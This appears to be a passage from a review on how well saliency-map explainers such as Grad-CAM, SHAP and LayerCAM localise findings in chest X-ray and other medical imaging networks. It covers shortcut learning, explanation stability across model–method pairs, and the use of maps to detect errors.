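When each finding has its own sigmoid output, a second finding cannot lower the first one's probability by competing with it, whereas a ball in an ImageNet photo can lower the probability of "dog" through the softmax. The gradients of the logit and of the probability also rank the pixels identically, so choosing between them matters less than with a softmax. The number of findings has no direct effect on a deletion score. These differences should make explanation simpler, so they are unlikely to be the reason for poor localisation.

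Arun et al. and Chapagai et al. started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. Features learned from photographs may be poorly suited to faint shadows in medical images, but neither team trained the same network from scratch for comparison.

These medical studies cannot show how much each difference contributes, because none of them ran the same explainers and scoring methods on ImageNet photographs or MNIST digits, or varied image size and the number of classes separately. A low score on X-rays therefore shows that an explainer has trouble with X-rays, but it does not show that the explainer's result on the original testbed failed to carry over.

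### A wrong map or a wrong network

A map can miss the radiologist's outline because the explainer incorrectly shows what the network uses, or because the network uses another part of the image. Arun and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). A network can learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapsed lung, and much of the tube may lie outside the outline.

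| | Network uses the collapsed lung | Network uses the tube |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful map | agrees with the radiologist | disagrees, and exposes the shortcut |
| Map that marks the lung regardless | agrees by luck | agrees, and hides the shortcut |

A localisation score rewards the map in the bottom right cell and penalises the one above it, although the penalised map is the only one from which a hospital could learn of the problem. Agreement with experts is therefore evidence of faithfulness only if the network is known to use the same evidence as the experts. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the network or the explainer caused the poor localisation. Digitally removing the tube and recording the change in the logit would help to find out, as with the watermarks on cats and dogs.

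In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues come closer to isolating a fault in the explainer. They altered chest X-rays so that a commercial prototype's area under the ROC curve fell by 8.6% while its saliency maps stayed the same. Experts had trouble identifying the altered images. A map scaled to a fixed range could also stay the same if all the evidence weakened equally, but even then the user would have no warning.

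For some networks, part of the question has an exact answer. DenseNet-121 averages each of its last feature maps over the grid and adds up the averages with learned weights. Chapagai and colleagues use a known consequence of this design. If $M_c(u,v)$ is the weighted sum of the feature maps at one cell of an $H \times W$ grid, and $b_c$ is the constant in the last layer, then

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(S_c - b_c)$$

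In DenseNet-121, a cell with a value of 50 on a 10×10 grid adds exactly 0.5 to the logit. Grad-CAM shows these values with the negative ones set to zero, so it accurately shows which cells raised the score. This isn't guaranteed for VGG16, because its fully connected layers treat each position differently. Even in DenseNet-121, it remains uncertain what each cell responds to, because its value also depends on pixels outside the square it covers.

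A map that accurately reports the last layer can still be a weak guide to the network's errors. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, and tested whether this could separate correct findings from false alarms. A value of 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation:

| DenseNet-121, findings reported as present | Training hospital | Stanford | Vietnam |
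|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the Grad-CAM map on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Network's own confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

At the Vietnamese hospitals, the maps carried some information about the network's errors, but less than the network's confidence did. When Chapagai and colleagues combined the two with a rule fitted at the training hospital, adding the maps made error detection in Vietnam worse. At the training hospital, predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, but in Vietnam the opposite was true. Much of the reversal probably came from a different mix of findings.

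Both networks had passed the randomisation test, so these maps depended on the learned weights. The maps for false alarms looked plausible because the misleading evidence was usually inside the chest too. The measure is coarse, since it counts a map as plausible even if it marks the wrong lung. A finer measure might detect more errors.

### Stability of a network and an explainer together

The position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) argues that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the explanation method. Elangovan and Ting trained DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3 to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They kept the ImageNet features fixed and trained only the final layer for the first ten rounds, then trained the whole network. Their main score measured how much the explanation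 maps for the same X-ray overlapped between rounds 8 and 19, using only images that all three networks classified correctly in both rounds.

The explainers were Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, a variant that weights each cell of a feature map by its own gradient. ResNet50V2 was the least stable network with both, but the other two networks swapped places:

| Overlap between maps | LayerCAM, DenseNet201 | LayerCAM, InceptionV3 | Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 | Grad-CAM++, InceptionV3 |
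|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.833 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.622 |
| Pneumonia | 0.711 | 0.774 | 0.677 | 0.606 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.617 | 0.775 | 0.615 | 0.688 |
| COVID-19 | 0.825 | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.404 |
| Lung opacity | 0.695 | 0.767 | 0.691 | 0.725 |
| Weighted average | 0.699 | 0.777 | 0.690 | 0.643 |

The bottom row overstates the reversal. In every class except pneumonia, the network that leads with one explainer also leads with the other. The average gives 53% of its weight to tuberculosis, the rarest class, which accounts for all of InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM. In a paired comparison of individual images, that lead was 0.019, which Elangovan and Ting call negligible. The COVID-19 row is better evidence for their position, because changing the explainer lowered InceptionV3's overlap from 0.720 to 0.404 and hardly affected DenseNet201's.

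A stable map is also not necessarily a correct one. The networks learned new features between the two rounds, so a faithful map may have had to change. An edge detector would score a perfect 1 because its output doesn't depend on the network. Explainers with broad maps can also look more stable, because two unrelated masks that each cover a share $p$ of the image have an expected overlap of about $p/(2-p)$. This is 0.67 for masks covering 80% of the image and 0.25 for masks covering 40%.

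Elangovan and Ting want authors to test such claims with at least two explainers, and regulators to record which explainer a medical device uses. Results from Chapagai and colleagues support this advice. They compared how strongly different explainers' maps concentrated on the chest. On DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed well, with rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, but on the vision transformer Grad-CAM's correlations with SHAP and LIME were only 0.08 to 0.22. Comparing Grad-CAM with SHAP on the convolutional network alone would not have revealed the disagreement on the transformer.

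How well a map matches an expert's annotations also depends on the network. In *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models* (2024), which used post-mortem scans to diagnose drowning, the median overlap with human annotations was 0.48 for AlexNet, 0.34 for VGG16 and 0.14 for InResV2. VGG16's maps covered 90% of the annotated area, but more than 60% of the area they highlighted was outside it. These figures do not measure how faithful the maps were to the networks.

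*A Study on the Interpretability of Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnostic Models* (2025) altered the images according to the maps and plotted the change in output for VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and an EfficientNet. The curves fell steadily for ResNet50 and DenseNet161 with most explainers and fluctuated for the EfficientNet. For VGG16 with SHAP and SmoothGrad, they rose before falling rapidly. The study interprets this as evidence that the maps cover the areas VGG16 uses, and attributes it to the network's simple structure. But if the test removed the most relevant pixels first, the initial rise is evidence against this interpretation, because removing pixels that support a diagnosis should lower its score from the start.
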